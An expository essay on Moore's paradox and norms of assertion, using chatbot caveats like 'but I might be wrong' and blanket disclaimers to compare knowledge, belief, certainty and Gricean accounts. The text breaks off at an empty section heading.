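# Moore's paradox and hedged claims in language model outputs

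## Moore's paradox and the ways chatbots qualify their claims

Moore's paradox is the absurdity of saying something like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", a sentence that contains no contradiction and may well be true. It is named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed such sentences in the 1940s. Philosophers have since used them to work out what people commit themselves to when they claim something. The sentences are also relevant to chatbots, whose answers often combine a plain statement of fact with a warning that it could be false.

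Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The core of the answer is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", which is correct. It could come with any of the following caveats ("caveat" here is a neutral word for anything that qualifies a claim):

(1) The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I don't know that it did.

(2) The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I may not know that.

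(3) The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I might be wrong.

(4) I think the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932.

(5) The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. (At the foot of the page, under this answer and every other: "This chatbot can make mistakes.")

Almost nobody would say (1), and a reader would suspect a mistake. "I might be wrong", "I think" and the footer are so familiar that people overlook them. Yet all five put the same date next to a sign that it may be unreliable.

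### What Moore noticed

Moore's example was an aside in an argument about ethics. Charles Stevenson had suggested that a person who calls Brutus right to stab Caesar is, in part, asserting his own approval of the stabbing. Moore replied, in Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a volume of essays on his work, that the person normally only implies approval. He explained "imply" with the example of a man who says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday. The man implies that he believes or knows he went. He does not assert that he believes it, because someone could check whether he went without finding out what he believed when he spoke. Nor does the belief follow from his having gone, since he could have gone and forgotten. So "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did" is logically possible but absurd to say.

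In the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I don't know that it did," the first half is about a bridge and the second is about the speaker. The sentence is true of the millions of people who have never learned the date, but none of them can sensibly say it.

Small changes to the sentence remove the oddity. "The bridge opened in 1932, but Tom doesn't know that it did" is an ordinary remark about Tom, even though it reports a fact that Tom cannot report about himself. "The bridge opened in 1932, but as a child I didn't know that it did" is fine too. McGlynn (2019), in *Suspicious Minds*, adds that a person can also suppose such a thing without any problem, for example by asking a friend to imagine that the bridge opened in 1932 and that neither of them knows it.

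The paradox also depends on the speaker putting the first half of the sentence forward as true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, describes a pupil called Robin whose teacher asks her to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". Nothing is wrong, because she was only reading the line. Williams (2013), in *Moore's Paradox and the Priority of Belief Thesis*, describes a quiz contestant who needs only to utter the right answer to win. The contestant can say that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok and then admit to having no beliefs about it either way, since everyone can tell that the answer was a guess.

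Moore's own explanation was that people learn from experience that speakers believe what they say in the great majority of cases, so hearers take the belief for granted. A speaker who then denies the belief contradicts that assumption. This explanation is probably incomplete. Williams points out that a sentence of this kind still sounds absurd to a hearer who knows the speaker is lying and therefore no longer assumes the belief. Littlejohn, in *Moore's Paradox and Assertion*, also finds it unclear how an implication as loosely specified as Moore's could produce absurdity. Many later philosophers have instead sought an explanation in a rule about what standing a person needs to claim something.

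### Not knowing, not believing, and believing the opposite

Moore's cinema-goer denies believing. The speaker of (1) denies knowing. Both sound absurd, as does the matching pair in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*: "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" and "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". Swapping the halves around doesn't help. If *p* stands for any claim, the two patterns are:

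- the knowledge version: *p*, but I don't know that *p*;
- the belief version: *p*, but I don't believe that *p*.

A sentence of either pattern is a Moorean sentence.

On the usual view, a person who knows something also believes it, so someone who doesn't believe that the bridge opened in 1932 doesn't know it either. But people can believe things they don't know. Someone who got the date from an unreliable friend may believe it firmly, and correctly, without knowing it. The knowledge version of the paradox therefore describes a less peculiar state of mind than the belief version, which makes its absurdity harder to explain. Holding a true opinion on poor grounds isn't strange, so the puzzle is why a speaker can't state the opinion flatly and then admit that the grounds are poor. Chatbot caveats are mostly closer to the knowledge version, since a speaker who adds "I might be wrong" to a claim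 admits that it may be unreliable but doesn't deny believing it.

The belief version itself covers two different things. Williams sets Moore's cinema sentence beside another that Moore published in 1944, "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not". In the cinema sentence the speaker lacks a true belief; in the other the speaker has a false one. With B for "I believe that" and ¬ for "not", the forms are

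*p* and ¬B*p* (I don't believe *p*), which philosophers call omissive, and

*p* and B¬*p* (I believe not-*p*), which they call commissive.

Someone who has never thought about the bridge fits only the omissive form, while someone convinced that it opened in 1942 fits the commissive form. This difference caused trouble for Moore because, as Littlejohn shows, he needed a separate assumption for each form: that asserting *p* implies believing *p*, and that asserting *p* implies not believing its opposite. The paradox has no commissive form for knowledge. McGlynn explains that people can only know what is true, so "the bridge opened in 1932, but I know that it didn't" is a plain contradiction, not a paradox.

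Moorean sentences may not always be absurd, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists the question as a recurring one. McGlynn discusses a case from the philosopher Annalisa Coliva in which Jane sincerely thinks her husband is faithful, yet keeps going through his pockets and lingering over his open laptop. After a friend introduces her to Freud, she concludes, "I do believe that Jim is unfaithful to me, but he is not". Coliva finds this legitimate because Jane is inferring a belief from her own behaviour, as an observer might, and isn't endorsing it. If she is right, whether a sentence of this form is absurd depends on what the speaker is committing to with each half, not just on the words.

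### Claims, hedges and disclaimers

To assert something is to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts "There is beer in the fridge", which would typically be an assertion, with a question ("Is there a beer in the fridge?"), a wish ("I wish there were a beer in the fridge") and an order ("Put a beer in the fridge!"). Someone who relies on the assertion and finds the fridge empty has a complaint against the speaker, but would have none if the speaker had only expressed a wish.

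A norm of assertion is a rule about what condition a speaker must meet before asserting *p*. People appeal to something like this rule when they ask "How do you know?" A colleague who picks a time at random and tells you the last train leaves then has done something wrong, even if the time turns out to be right. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule requires knowledge, belief, good evidence, certainty or only truth.

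A hedge is a caveat that a speaker attaches to a single claim. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, begin by contrasting "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". The speaker puts forward the same proposition in both, but takes less responsibility for it by adding "I think". Their other examples include "reportedly", "perhaps" and "if I'm not mistaken", which is similar to the chatbot's "but I might be wrong". Some added words, such as "frankly", are not hedges, since "Frankly, Jane left the party" is, if anything, blunter than the plain version.

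The same word can also hedge in one conversation and not in another. If the question was "Who left the party?", then "Jane probably left" is a cautious answer about Jane. If the question was "Who *probably* left the party?", the same reply is a full-strength claim about a probability, and Benton and van Elswyk do not count it as hedging. A weakened claim is one that the speaker still puts forward, but with less commitment than a flat statement carries.

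A blanket disclaimer is a fixed warning that covers every statement. A tour guide gives one by opening a walk with "I do get dates wrong now and then", and a historian does the same by admitting in a preface that some errors must remain. Neither says which statements to doubt. The chatbot footer works the same way, except that the company put it there before anyone asked a question.

Retraction means taking back a claim, so that the speaker no longer answers for it. For example, a speaker might say, "Jane left the party. No, scrap that, I was thinking of Joan." A friend who then tells others that Jane left can't blame the speaker.

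These definitions partly sort the five sentences. Only (1), with "but I don't know that it did", is a Moorean sentence. The speaker of (2), "but I may not know that", leaves open that they do know. "I think", in (4), is the standard example of a hedge, and it lets a speaker deny knowledge without sounding odd. Benton and van Elswyk find "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" perfectly normal. Adding "I think" to (1) gives "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I don't know that it did", which sounds just as normal.

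Example (3), "but I might be wrong", is the awkward one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people find "*p*, but I'm not certain that *p*" just as bad as the knowledge and belief versions. "I might be wrong" seems to admit much the same as "I'm not certain", but people add it to flat statements all the time and hardly anyone objects. Perhaps people tolerate a mild absurdity in ordinary conversation, or perhaps the caveat changes what the speaker is doing with the first half of the sentence.

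### What a caveat might do to the claim

If a caveat does affect an earlier claim, it could do so in several ways. It might retract the claim, so that a chatbot answer that gives a date and ends in "but I might be wrong" leaves the user with no date at all. It might weaken the claim, so that the chatbot still gives a date but less firmly, as when a witness says "I think the car was blue". Or it might leave the claim at full strength and only disclaim responsibility for the consequences, as a cloakroom does when it accepts coats under a sign reading "Coats left at owner's risk". "I think" may work differently from a footer. It is also unclear whether a chatbot can assert anything, and if it can't, retraction and weakening would have to mean something different for a chatbot than for a person.

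The choice between these readings affects what a user should do next. If the caveat retracts the claim, someone who needs the opening date for a museum caption has no answer and has to look elsewhere. If it weakens the claim, she can use it to decide how carefully to check the date, provided that the chatbot hedges more where it is more often wrong. If it only disclaims responsibility, the date is as trustworthy as it would be without the caveat, and she has learned only that nobody will compensate her if it is wrong. A wrong date in a caption means a reprint, but the same footer appears under answers about drug doses and filing deadlines, where errors can be more serious.

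## What "p, but I don't know that p" shows about the norm of assertion

Sentence (1), "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I don't know that it did", can be true, so the best-known explanation of its absurdity concerns the act of asserting it. In the 1990s the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that one rule, the knowledge norm, governs assertion: "One must: assert p only if one knows that p." Williamson treats knowledge as a kind of authority. He compares someone who asserts without knowing to someone who gives an order without the rank to give it, a comparison Benton adopts in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*.

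### Williamson's argument

Write K for "I know that", and suppose that a speaker asserts (1) while obeying the norm.

1. She knows the whole of what she asserts: K(*p* and ¬K*p*).
2. Whoever knows a conjunction knows each half. So she knows *p* (K*p*), and she also knows that she doesn't know *p* (K¬K*p*).
3. People can only know what is true. Since she knows that she doesn't know *p*, she doesn't know *p* (¬K*p*).
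4. So she both knows *p* and doesn't know *p*, which is impossible.

So nobody can assert (1) while obeying the norm. The argument makes two assumptions about knowledge. Fawell calls the one at step 2 plausible in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, and hardly anyone disputes the one at step 3.

The contradiction comes from supposing that the speaker has the standing to assert (1), not from (1) itself, which is why close variants don't produce one. Tom's friend can know that the bridge opened in 1932 and know that Tom doesn't know it. An adult can know the date and know that she didn't know it as a child. A person who asks a friend to imagine something isn't asserting it, so the norm doesn't apply.

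This isn't quite enough to explain the absurdity, because people often break rules without sounding absurd. The colleague who picks a train time at random breaks the knowledge norm but sounds normal. But anyone who hears (1) can tell from the words alone that the speaker lacks the standing to assert it. Defenders of the norm usually explain this by saying that, because the norm is in force, someone who asserts *p* presents herself as knowing *p*. As Turri (2011) puts it in *The Express Knowledge Account of Assertion*, what the speaker of (1) asserts is inconsistent with how she represents herself.

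### Why a belief norm doesn't do the same work

The same reasoning covers the belief version, "The bridge opened in 1932, but I don't believe that it did". If the speaker knows the whole sentence, she knows the first half, and on the usual view she therefore believes it. But she also knows the second half, so she doesn't believe it, which is a contradiction. Knowing the commissive form ("but I believe that it didn't") would instead require her to believe both that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it didn't. People can perhaps hold both beliefs, but they can't do so reasonably.

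Replacing the knowledge norm with a belief norm, "assert *p* only if you believe that *p*", would make (1) permissible. Benton (2011), in *Two More for the Knowledge Account of Assertion*, gives a general test for such norms, on which a norm forbids "*p*, and I don't X that *p*" if it is impossible to stand in the required relation to that whole sentence. For (1), the belief norm requires B(*p* and ¬K*p*), which means believing *p* and believing that one doesn't know *p*. This is possible, since the person who got the date from an unreliable friend may believe it and also recognise that her friend's word isn't good enough for knowledge. She obeys the belief norm when she asserts (1), and what she asserts is true.

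The belief norm handles the belief version better than it handles (1). To obey the norm when asserting the belief version, a speaker must believe *p* and also believe that she doesn't believe *p*. The second belief is then false, and so is the sentence. This isn't an outright contradiction, since people can be wrong about their own beliefs, but it means that nobody can obey the norm and assert the belief version truly. The norm doesn't rule this out for (1).

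Requiring good evidence as well as belief doesn't help much. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets has excellent grounds for believing that it will lose, but most philosophers think she doesn't know that it will. So she has good grounds for both halves of "This ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will", which still sounds bad. Defenders of the weaker norms have one good reply, which Benton mentions in a note. If knowledge is also the standard for belief, then someone who believes *p* while thinking that she doesn't know it is already at fault before she says anything, and the belief norm can explain why the sentence sounds bad. This reply still requires knowledge, but for belief rather than for assertion.

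Ordinary conversation provides evidence for the knowledge norm beyond Moorean sentences. People treat "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" as the same request. They decline to answer by saying "I don't know" or "I can't say", as though they aren't permitted to answer without knowing. Benton points out that challenges get more aggressive as they get more explicit, from "How do you know?" through "Do you know that?" to "You don't know that!" His earlier paper connects these challenges to (1). Suppose a woman says that it is snowing and, when asked how she knows, cheerfully replies that she doesn't, but that it is snowing all the same. Her statements together amount to a Moorean sentence, and they sound just as wrong when spread over a conversation. Benton takes this as a reason to look for a single explanation of the challenges and the Moorean sentences, and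 only knowledge seems to fit both.

The most common objection to the knowledge norm is that it counts too many assertions as improper. A tourist who repeats a misprinted date from a good guidebook doesn't know what she asserts, yet nobody would blame her. Williamson answers that an assertion can be reasonable without being permissible. In Keith DeRose's terms, an assertion has primary propriety if the speaker knows what she asserts, and secondary propriety if she reasonably believes that she knows it. The tourist breaks the rule but has an excuse, like a driver who speeds because her speedometer is faulty. Graham (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* that the rule people actually enforce doesn't even require truth.

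### "But I may not know that"

Sentence (2) is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I may not know that". It looks like a more hedged version of (1), so the same argument might seem to rule it out.

"May" here means "for all I know". To say that something is so for all I know is to say that I don't know it to be false. So "for all I know, I don't know *p*" means that I don't know that I do know *p*, or ¬KK*p* in symbols. Sentence (2) is then

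*p* and ¬KK*p*.

Suppose a speaker asserts (2), "*p*, but I don't know that I know *p*", and obeys the knowledge norm. By the same steps as before, she knows *p* and doesn't know that she knows *p*. These contradict each other only if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, a claim philosophers call the KK principle. So the argument shows that (2) is unknowable, as (1) is, only if the KK principle is true.

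A small model shows that the argument really can stop here. Suppose a woman looks at a distant tree and judges by eye that it is more than 20 metres tall. Call that claim *p*, and consider three situations:

- in *w* the tree is 22 metres tall;
- in *v* it is 21 metres tall;
- in *u* it is 20 metres tall.

Her eyesight can rule out a tree two metres shorter than the real one, but not one metre shorter. So *w* leaves open *w* and *v*, *v* leaves open *v* and *u*, and *u* leaves open only itself. (Real eyesight would also leave open a slightly taller tree, but adding that changes none of the answers below, provided she already knows that no tree there is taller than 22 metres.) She knows a claim in a situation if the claim is true in every situation left open there.

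| | *w* (22 m) | *v* (21 m) | *u* (20 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*: the tree is over 20 m | true | true | false |
| She knows *p* | yes | no | no |
| She knows that she knows *p* | no | no | no |
| (1): *p*, and she doesn't know *p* | false | true | false |
| (2): *p*, and she doesn't know that she knows *p* | true | true | false |
| She knows (1) | no | no | no |
| She knows (2) | yes | no | no |

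At *w* she knows that the tree is over 20 metres, because *p* is true at both *w* and *v*, the only situations she can't rule out. But at *v* she wouldn't know it, because she couldn't rule out *u*, where *p* is false. So at *w* she doesn't know that she knows. Sentence (2) is true at both *w* and *v*, so at *w* she knows all of it. Sentence (1) is true only at *v*, where she doesn't know it. The knowledge norm on its own therefore permits her to assert (2) at *w* but forbids her ever to assert (1).

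Someone who accepts KK will say that the model misdescribes knowledge. On their view, if *w* leaves *v* open and *v* leaves *u* open, *w* must leave *u* open too, and then she doesn't know *p* at *w*. The model can't settle this dispute, because it shows only that (2) is knowable on some consistent picture of knowledge.

Fawell gives a more everyday case against KK. George, a door-to-door salesman, knows how many colours his vacuum cleaners come in but has never asked himself whether he knows it. He may therefore have no belief about whether he knows it, in which case he doesn't know that he knows it. Many defenders of KK respond by weakening the principle so that George is not a counterexample. On the weaker version, anyone who knows *p* is in a position to know that she knows it, even if she hasn't formed the belief.

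The weaker principle no longer clearly explains what is wrong with (2). It implies that the speaker is in a position to know that she knows *p*, which is consistent with her not actually knowing it, as (2) adds. One could argue that anybody who says "I may not know that" has considered the question, and that considering it turns a position to know into knowledge. Fawell replies that a person can consider a question and still fail to draw the obvious conclusion, or draw it for a silly reason, such as the pattern of a friend's tea leaves. George could find out that he knows by thinking for a moment, but the woman looking at the tree can't work out whether she is in *w* or *v*, however long she thinks.

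Simon Goldstein has proposed another way to block the result. On his view, knowledge is fragile in that a person who learns that she doesn't know that she knows *p* thereby stops knowing *p*. That would make (2) unknowable without KK, since knowing (2) requires knowing its second half. Fawell doubts this view, and imagines a man who wants to be famous for knowing nothing, and whose ambition makes it psychologically impossible for him to believe that he knows where his house is. The man could realise this about himself and still fill in his address correctly on every form. The case is strange, but it doesn't look impossible.

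### Sosa's objection and Benton's reply

Sosa (2009), in *Dubious Assertions*, objects that if the knowledge norm permits (2), it doesn't explain why (2) sounds odd. His example is "*p*, but I don't know whether I know that *p*". For a speaker who knows *p*, this is equivalent to (2), because she can't know that she *doesn't* know it. A main argument for the knowledge norm is that it explains why Moorean sentences sound odd, but Sosa argues that the explanation doesn't extend to the sentences most like them.

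The defender could adopt KK, but Williamson and most other recent defenders of the norm reject it. Or she could strengthen the norm, so that a speaker must know that she knows what she asserts. *Doubting Assertion* (Bergamaschi Ganapini 2016) explains why Sosa thinks this is hopeless. The stronger norm would deal with (2), but not with "*p*, but I don't know whether I know that I know it", which would require a still stronger norm, and so on for every further level.

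Benton, in *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions* (2013), answers first that the two sentences are bad in different ways. The halves of (1) clash, while (2) is only clunky and can be acceptable in the right setting. Suppose a speaker knows that the Giants won the 1954 World Series, and a friend disagrees. The disagreement might make her unsure whether she knows it but leave her quite confident that they won. She could then say "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know whether I know that", but not "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know that they did". The knowledge norm predicts roughly this difference, since (2) is knowable and (1) isn't.

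In his second answer, Benton grants that (2) is defective and calls the defect carelessness. The speaker asserts *p* while admitting that she doesn't know whether she is entitled to assert it. If she has suspended judgement on whether she knows *p*, she has no reasonable belief that she knows it, so her assertion lacks secondary propriety even when it has primary propriety. Fawell objects that a speaker can reasonably believe that she knows *p* while recognising that this belief falls short of knowledge, in which case she can assert (2) with secondary propriety. Martin Montminy had already raised the same possibility against Benton.

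The tree model suggests how to patch the hole. At *w* the woman knows (2), but at *v*, which she can't rule out, she wouldn't. So she doesn't know that she knows (2). This is no accident of the example. If she knew that she knew (2), she could work out that the following holds:

K*p* and ¬KK*p*.

That is "I know *p*, but I don't know that I know it", which is (1) with "I know *p*" in place of *p*, and Williamson's argument shows that nobody can know it. So a speaker who asserts (2) may be obeying the knowledge norm, but she can never know that she is. She may also not know this when she asserts *p* by itself, but with (2) her ignorance is guaranteed, and a listener can tell from the words alone. The seriousness of this fault seems about right for how awkward (2) sounds. The argument assumes that a person who knows something also knows what she can deduce from it, at least in a case this simple,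 and Fawell regards the principle behind that step as controversial.

Fawell's own solution is to change the norm to "assert *p* only if you *believe* that you know *p*." Someone who asserts (2) must then believe that she knows the whole sentence. If she is reasonable, she will also believe that she knows *p* and that she knows that she doesn't know that she knows it. Fawell argues that this belief is irrational whether or not it could be true, because a moment's thought shows that it could never amount to knowledge. A parallel argument applies to (1), so his norm rules out both sentences without relying on KK. But it also implies that the two are bad in much the same way, which is a drawback for anyone who shares Benton's feeling that (2) is much less bad.

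Bergamaschi Ganapini thinks that (2) can even have a sensible use. She borrows J. L. Austin's idea that saying "I know" goes beyond plain assertion because it gives the listener one's word. The speaker of (2) would then be asserting the date while declining to guarantee it. Her example is a football fan who says that Germany didn't win the 1982 World Cup. When a companion asks whether she knows that, the fan can't quite say yes, but she can still defend the claim by explaining how many matches she has watched and how reliable she is about the sport.

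On balance, Sosa's objection doesn't seem to refute the knowledge norm. But it does show that the norm must be supplemented when the caveat is even slightly weaker than (1), as most caveats in ordinary speech are.

### "But I might be wrong"

Sentence (3), "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but I might be wrong", sounds the most natural of the three and is the hardest to classify, because "I might be wrong" has at least two meanings.

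It can mean that, for all I know, the bridge didn't open in 1932, which amounts to saying that I don't know that it did. Benton notes in passing that "It might be raining" is much like "I don't know it's not raining", and the same goes for the negative. On this reading (3) is equivalent to (1), so nobody can know it and the knowledge norm forbids asserting it.

It can also be an admission of general fallibility. An archivist who misdates one photograph in a thousand can know that a particular picture dates from 1932 because the photographer wrote the date on the back. She can also know her own error rate, so she can know both halves of "This was taken in 1932, but I do make mistakes" without contradiction. On this reading, (3) is weaker than both (1) and (2), because a person who admits she is fallible hasn't said that she may fail to know this particular thing.

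Spelling out the first meaning helps show which one people have in mind. "The bridge opened in 1932, but it might not have opened in 1932" is hard to make sense of. If people took (3) to mean only that, it should sound just as bad, but it doesn't. So either people usually hear (3) as an admission of fallibility, or they hear the caveat as qualifying the claim before it.

The two meanings are sometimes hard to distinguish. The lottery ticket holder's only evidence that her ticket will lose is the general odds, so when she admits that tickets sometimes win, she admits that hers might. The archivist has evidence for the particular claim, namely the writing on the back of the photograph. A general admission of fallibility seems harmless when the speaker has some ground for the particular claim besides her overall track record. When the track record is all she has, the general admission becomes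 an admission about the particular claim, and (3) amounts to (1).

### Whether assertion requires so much

All of this assumes that the absurdity of (1) comes from a demanding rule about assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject this assumption. They think people may assert what they merely believe, that belief itself requires very little confidence, and that a speaker may even assert something she considers less likely than not.

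Two examples from ordinary conversation bear on whether assertion requires knowledge. In one, John is bringing a takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks it 55% likely that he will choose Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When asked what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would object. In the other, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. When asked who she thinks will win, a colleague says "It'll be Claire", although the chance is only one in four. If these replies are assertions, the speakers don't know that what they assert is true.

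Mandelkern and Dorst also use the evidence from challenges against the knowledge norm. If Liam says "John will bring Indian", a listener can ask "Do you know that?" or "Are you sure?", but it would be peculiar to ask "Do you *think* that?" They argue that the last question is redundant because asserting something already conveys that one thinks it, whereas an answer to either of the first two would add new information. A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that the listener is checking whether Liam has obeyed the norm. But obeying it also requires belief, so it is unclear why the listener can't check for that.

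Their best example is a game show. The host asks when the Seven Years' War started. The contestant says she knows only that it was some time in the 1700s, and the host tells her to guess. She says, "The war started in 1760." The correct year is 1756, but her answer is still a perfectly good thing to say, and so was her earlier admission that she didn't know. But even here she can't combine the two and say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did."

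This is a serious problem for Williamson's explanation. If its defender says that guesses aren't assertions, so the knowledge norm doesn't apply during the game, then the norm can't explain why the combined sentence is still bad. The defender could look for a separate explanation that applies only to guesses, but it would probably explain ordinary cases of (1) too, making the knowledge norm unnecessary there. The combined sentence isn't bad simply because the contestant's state of mind is irrelevant, since she could acceptably have said "The war started in 1760, and I'm sure of that".

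The second argument concerns sentences in which the speaker asserts something but admits to being less than perfectly certain of it. Mandelkern and Dorst find it bad to say that John will bring Indian food but there is the tiniest chance he won't, or that Miriam lost but one wouldn't bet one's life on it. People can know something without being willing to bet their lives on it, so a rule of assertion that explained every such sentence would have to require absolute certainty. That would be too strict, because a shop assistant could then hardly tell anyone where to find the squash.

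One alternative to a strong norm is a rule about pretence called Epistemic Posturing. While asserting *p*, the speaker must act as if she were absolutely certain of *p*. She needn't be certain, and she can drop the act once the assertion is over. She can therefore say "The war started in 1760. That's only a guess, and I don't know if it's right", because the admission is a separate act. The quiz contestant in Williams's example, who names Bangkok and then admits to having no belief about it, fits this pattern. Similarly, the order "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds wrong, although no rule forbids giving orders that people may disobey.

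Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist, and call it little more than a compact description of their observations. This is a weakness, because Williamson derives the badness of (1) from a norm with independent support, while they come close to stipulating it. But their objections don't depend on the rule, and the game show case is especially hard to explain away.

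### Certainty, a hidden "I know", and Grice

One response to the sentences about tiny chances is to accept that assertion requires certainty. Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* (2020) defends a norm of this kind, developing a view of Jason Stanley's. The certainty is epistemic, so it depends on how strong the speaker's epistemic position is, not on how sure she feels.

The appeal of a certainty norm is easiest to see by applying Williamson's reasoning to certainty instead of knowledge. "The bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain that it did" sounds bad to many people. The knowledge norm allows it, given that people can know things without being certain of them. A speaker could know the date and also know that she isn't certain of it. Under a certainty norm, she would have to be certain of the date and certain that she isn't certain of it, which is a contradiction because nothing false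 is certain in this sense. If (1) counts against the belief norm because that norm allows it, then this sentence should count against the knowledge norm for the same reason. A certainty norm also forbids (1), provided that a speaker knows whatever is certain for her.

One objection to the certainty norm is that people are certain of very little. Vollet replies that "certain" is context-sensitive, so what counts as certain in a chat about takeaways might not count in a laboratory. Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that this works. If the standard can shift so readily between remarks, it should also be able to shift mid-sentence. Then "John will bring Indian, but I'm not absolutely certain of it" should sound fine, with a low standard for the first half and a high one for the second.

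Van Elswyk's *Representing knowledge* offers a grammatical explanation instead. It proposes that a plain declarative sentence contains an unspoken "I know", in the position that "I think" occupies in "The bridge opened in 1932, I think". Sentence (1) then means "The bridge opened in 1932 (I know), but I don't know that it did", which is a contradiction. The belief version is bad for the same reason, because knowing requires believing. The proposal also explains why adding "I think" removes the problem, since it replaces the unspoken "I know". On this view, (1) is evidence about what sentences mean rather than about a rule for asserting in particular, and van Elswyk suggests that linguistics may be able to do without the notion of assertion altogether.

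The hidden phrase need not express the speaker's own point of view. Van Elswyk discusses Wittgenstein's example of a railway announcer who has to report that a train is about to arrive and adds, "Personally, I do not believe that". This is acceptable because the announcement represents what the railway knows, while the remark concerns the announcer. The two halves contradict each other only if they express the same point of view.

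The game show is also a problem for van Elswyk's view. If "The war started in 1760" contained a silent "I know", the contestant would be claiming to know what she has just said she doesn't know, and her guess would sound as bad as "OK, hm. I know that the war started in 1760". Van Elswyk could perhaps reply that guesses lack the hidden phrase, but then "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" should be acceptable as a guess, and it isn't.

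Finally, some philosophers try to explain (1) without any rule special to assertion. They appeal to general principles of cooperative conversation like those Paul Grice described, such as that speakers should have adequate evidence for what they say. On this approach, someone who utters (1) offers information and then tells her listener not to rely on it, which defeats the purpose of offering it. Williamson himself has used a similar idea to explain (2). The Gricean approach also has the advantage of treating caveats as a matter of degree, since a small warning undermines a remark less than a large one. Fawell, however, describes a speaker who expects her listener to ignore whatever she says on the subject. Her caveat can't frustrate any hope of being relied on, because she has none, yet her sentence is just as odd. The Gricean could reply by appealing to what speakers *normally* intend,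 but that comes close to reintroducing a rule about assertion.

The accounts make different predictions. Since (3) read as doubt about *p* is equivalent to (1), the two share a column.

| Account | (1), or (3) as doubt about *p* | (2) | (3) as general fallibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief norm | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Knowledge norm | forbidden | allowed if KK is false | allowed |
| Believe-that-you-know norm (Fawell) | forbidden to a reasonable speaker | forbidden to a reasonable speaker | allowed |
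| Certainty norm (Vollet) | forbidden, if certainty brings knowledge | forbidden only if certainty brings knowing that one knows | allowed by everyday standards of certainty |
| Hidden "I know" (van Elswyk) | contradictory | consistent if KK is false | consistent |
| Posturing (Mandelkern and Dorst) | bad in one breath, fine in two | probably the same as (1) | fine |
| Gricean | self-defeating | mildly self-defeating | often useful |

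The middle column best distinguishes the accounts, but its evidence is the weakest, because Fawell finds (2) definitely faulty and Benton finds it only clumsy. The first column mainly counts against the belief norm, at least when that norm is taken alone.

None of the accounts easily explains (3) when the speaker means that this particular date may be false. People say such things in one breath, and listeners don't find them absurd. Mandelkern and Dorst discuss a sentence that raises the same difficulty, "The war—I'm just guessing here, I don't know—started in 1760", and suggest two ways to understand it. The speaker may be asserting only that her guess is 1760, in which case she never flatly claims that the war started then. Or she may be performing two acts, first asserting the date and then hedging that assertion.

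## Three readings of a caveat: retraction, weakened claim, disclaimer

Mandelkern and Dorst give two readings of "The war—I'm just guessing here, I don't know—started in 1760", and on both, the words between the dashes change what the speaker is doing when she gives the date. Benton and van Elswyk ask three questions about such changes: what commitment a claim carries before a hedge weakens it, how the hedge weakens it, and whether the result is still an assertion. Their answers cover caveats that weaken a claim. Retractions and disclaimers need separate treatment, because a speaker can take a claim back, or refuse the blame for it, without saying how good her evidence is.

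### What a hedge weakens a claim from

Benton and van Elswyk think that a flat claim presents the speaker as knowing, and that a hedge presents her as falling short of that. Their evidence is what speakers can and can't add to a claim:

- "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" is absurd.
- "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is fine.
- "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is odd.

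A speaker who makes a flat claim presents herself as knowing it, so the claim clashes with a denial that she knows. She can deny knowledge after saying "I believe" because she hasn't presented herself as knowing. If she then says she does know, the hedge seems unnecessary, since someone who knows has no need to say "I believe". The same is true of "evidently" and "perhaps".

Benton also points out that "It is raining, I believe" sounds natural while "It is raining, I know" usually doesn't. His explanation is that a flat claim already expresses knowledge, so "I know" is redundant. McKinnon and Turri, in *Irksome assertions*, object that redundant phrases like this often sound perfectly good. A master whose servant asks for orders can reply, "You will, I command, clean the stables." Someone asked to guess the weather can say, "It'll rain tomorrow, I guess." These examples weaken the argument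 from "I know", but they don't affect the contrast between the first two sentences about Jane, which is the more important evidence.

In *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle use the data to argue generally against weaker norms of assertion. If a flat claim required only reasonable belief, then "The talk was about population ethics" and "The talk was about population ethics, I reasonably believe" would commit a speaker to the same thing. But the second is plainly weaker. The same argument works against most standards weaker than knowledge.

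Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle's argument also challenges a reply that defenders of the belief norm can make about Moorean sentences, that belief itself requires knowledge. If it did, "I believe" would commit a speaker to as much as a flat claim does, and nobody could use it to hedge. They conclude that knowledge is not the standard for belief, even if it is the standard for assertion.

None of this rules out Mandelkern and Dorst's view that a person making a flat claim only has to act as if she were certain. On that view, a speaker who says "I think" is no longer acting certain, so her claim will sound weaker whatever she knows. The data show that flat claims present the speaker as being in a strong position to know, but they are less decisive about whether she must actually be in one.

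### How the weakening works

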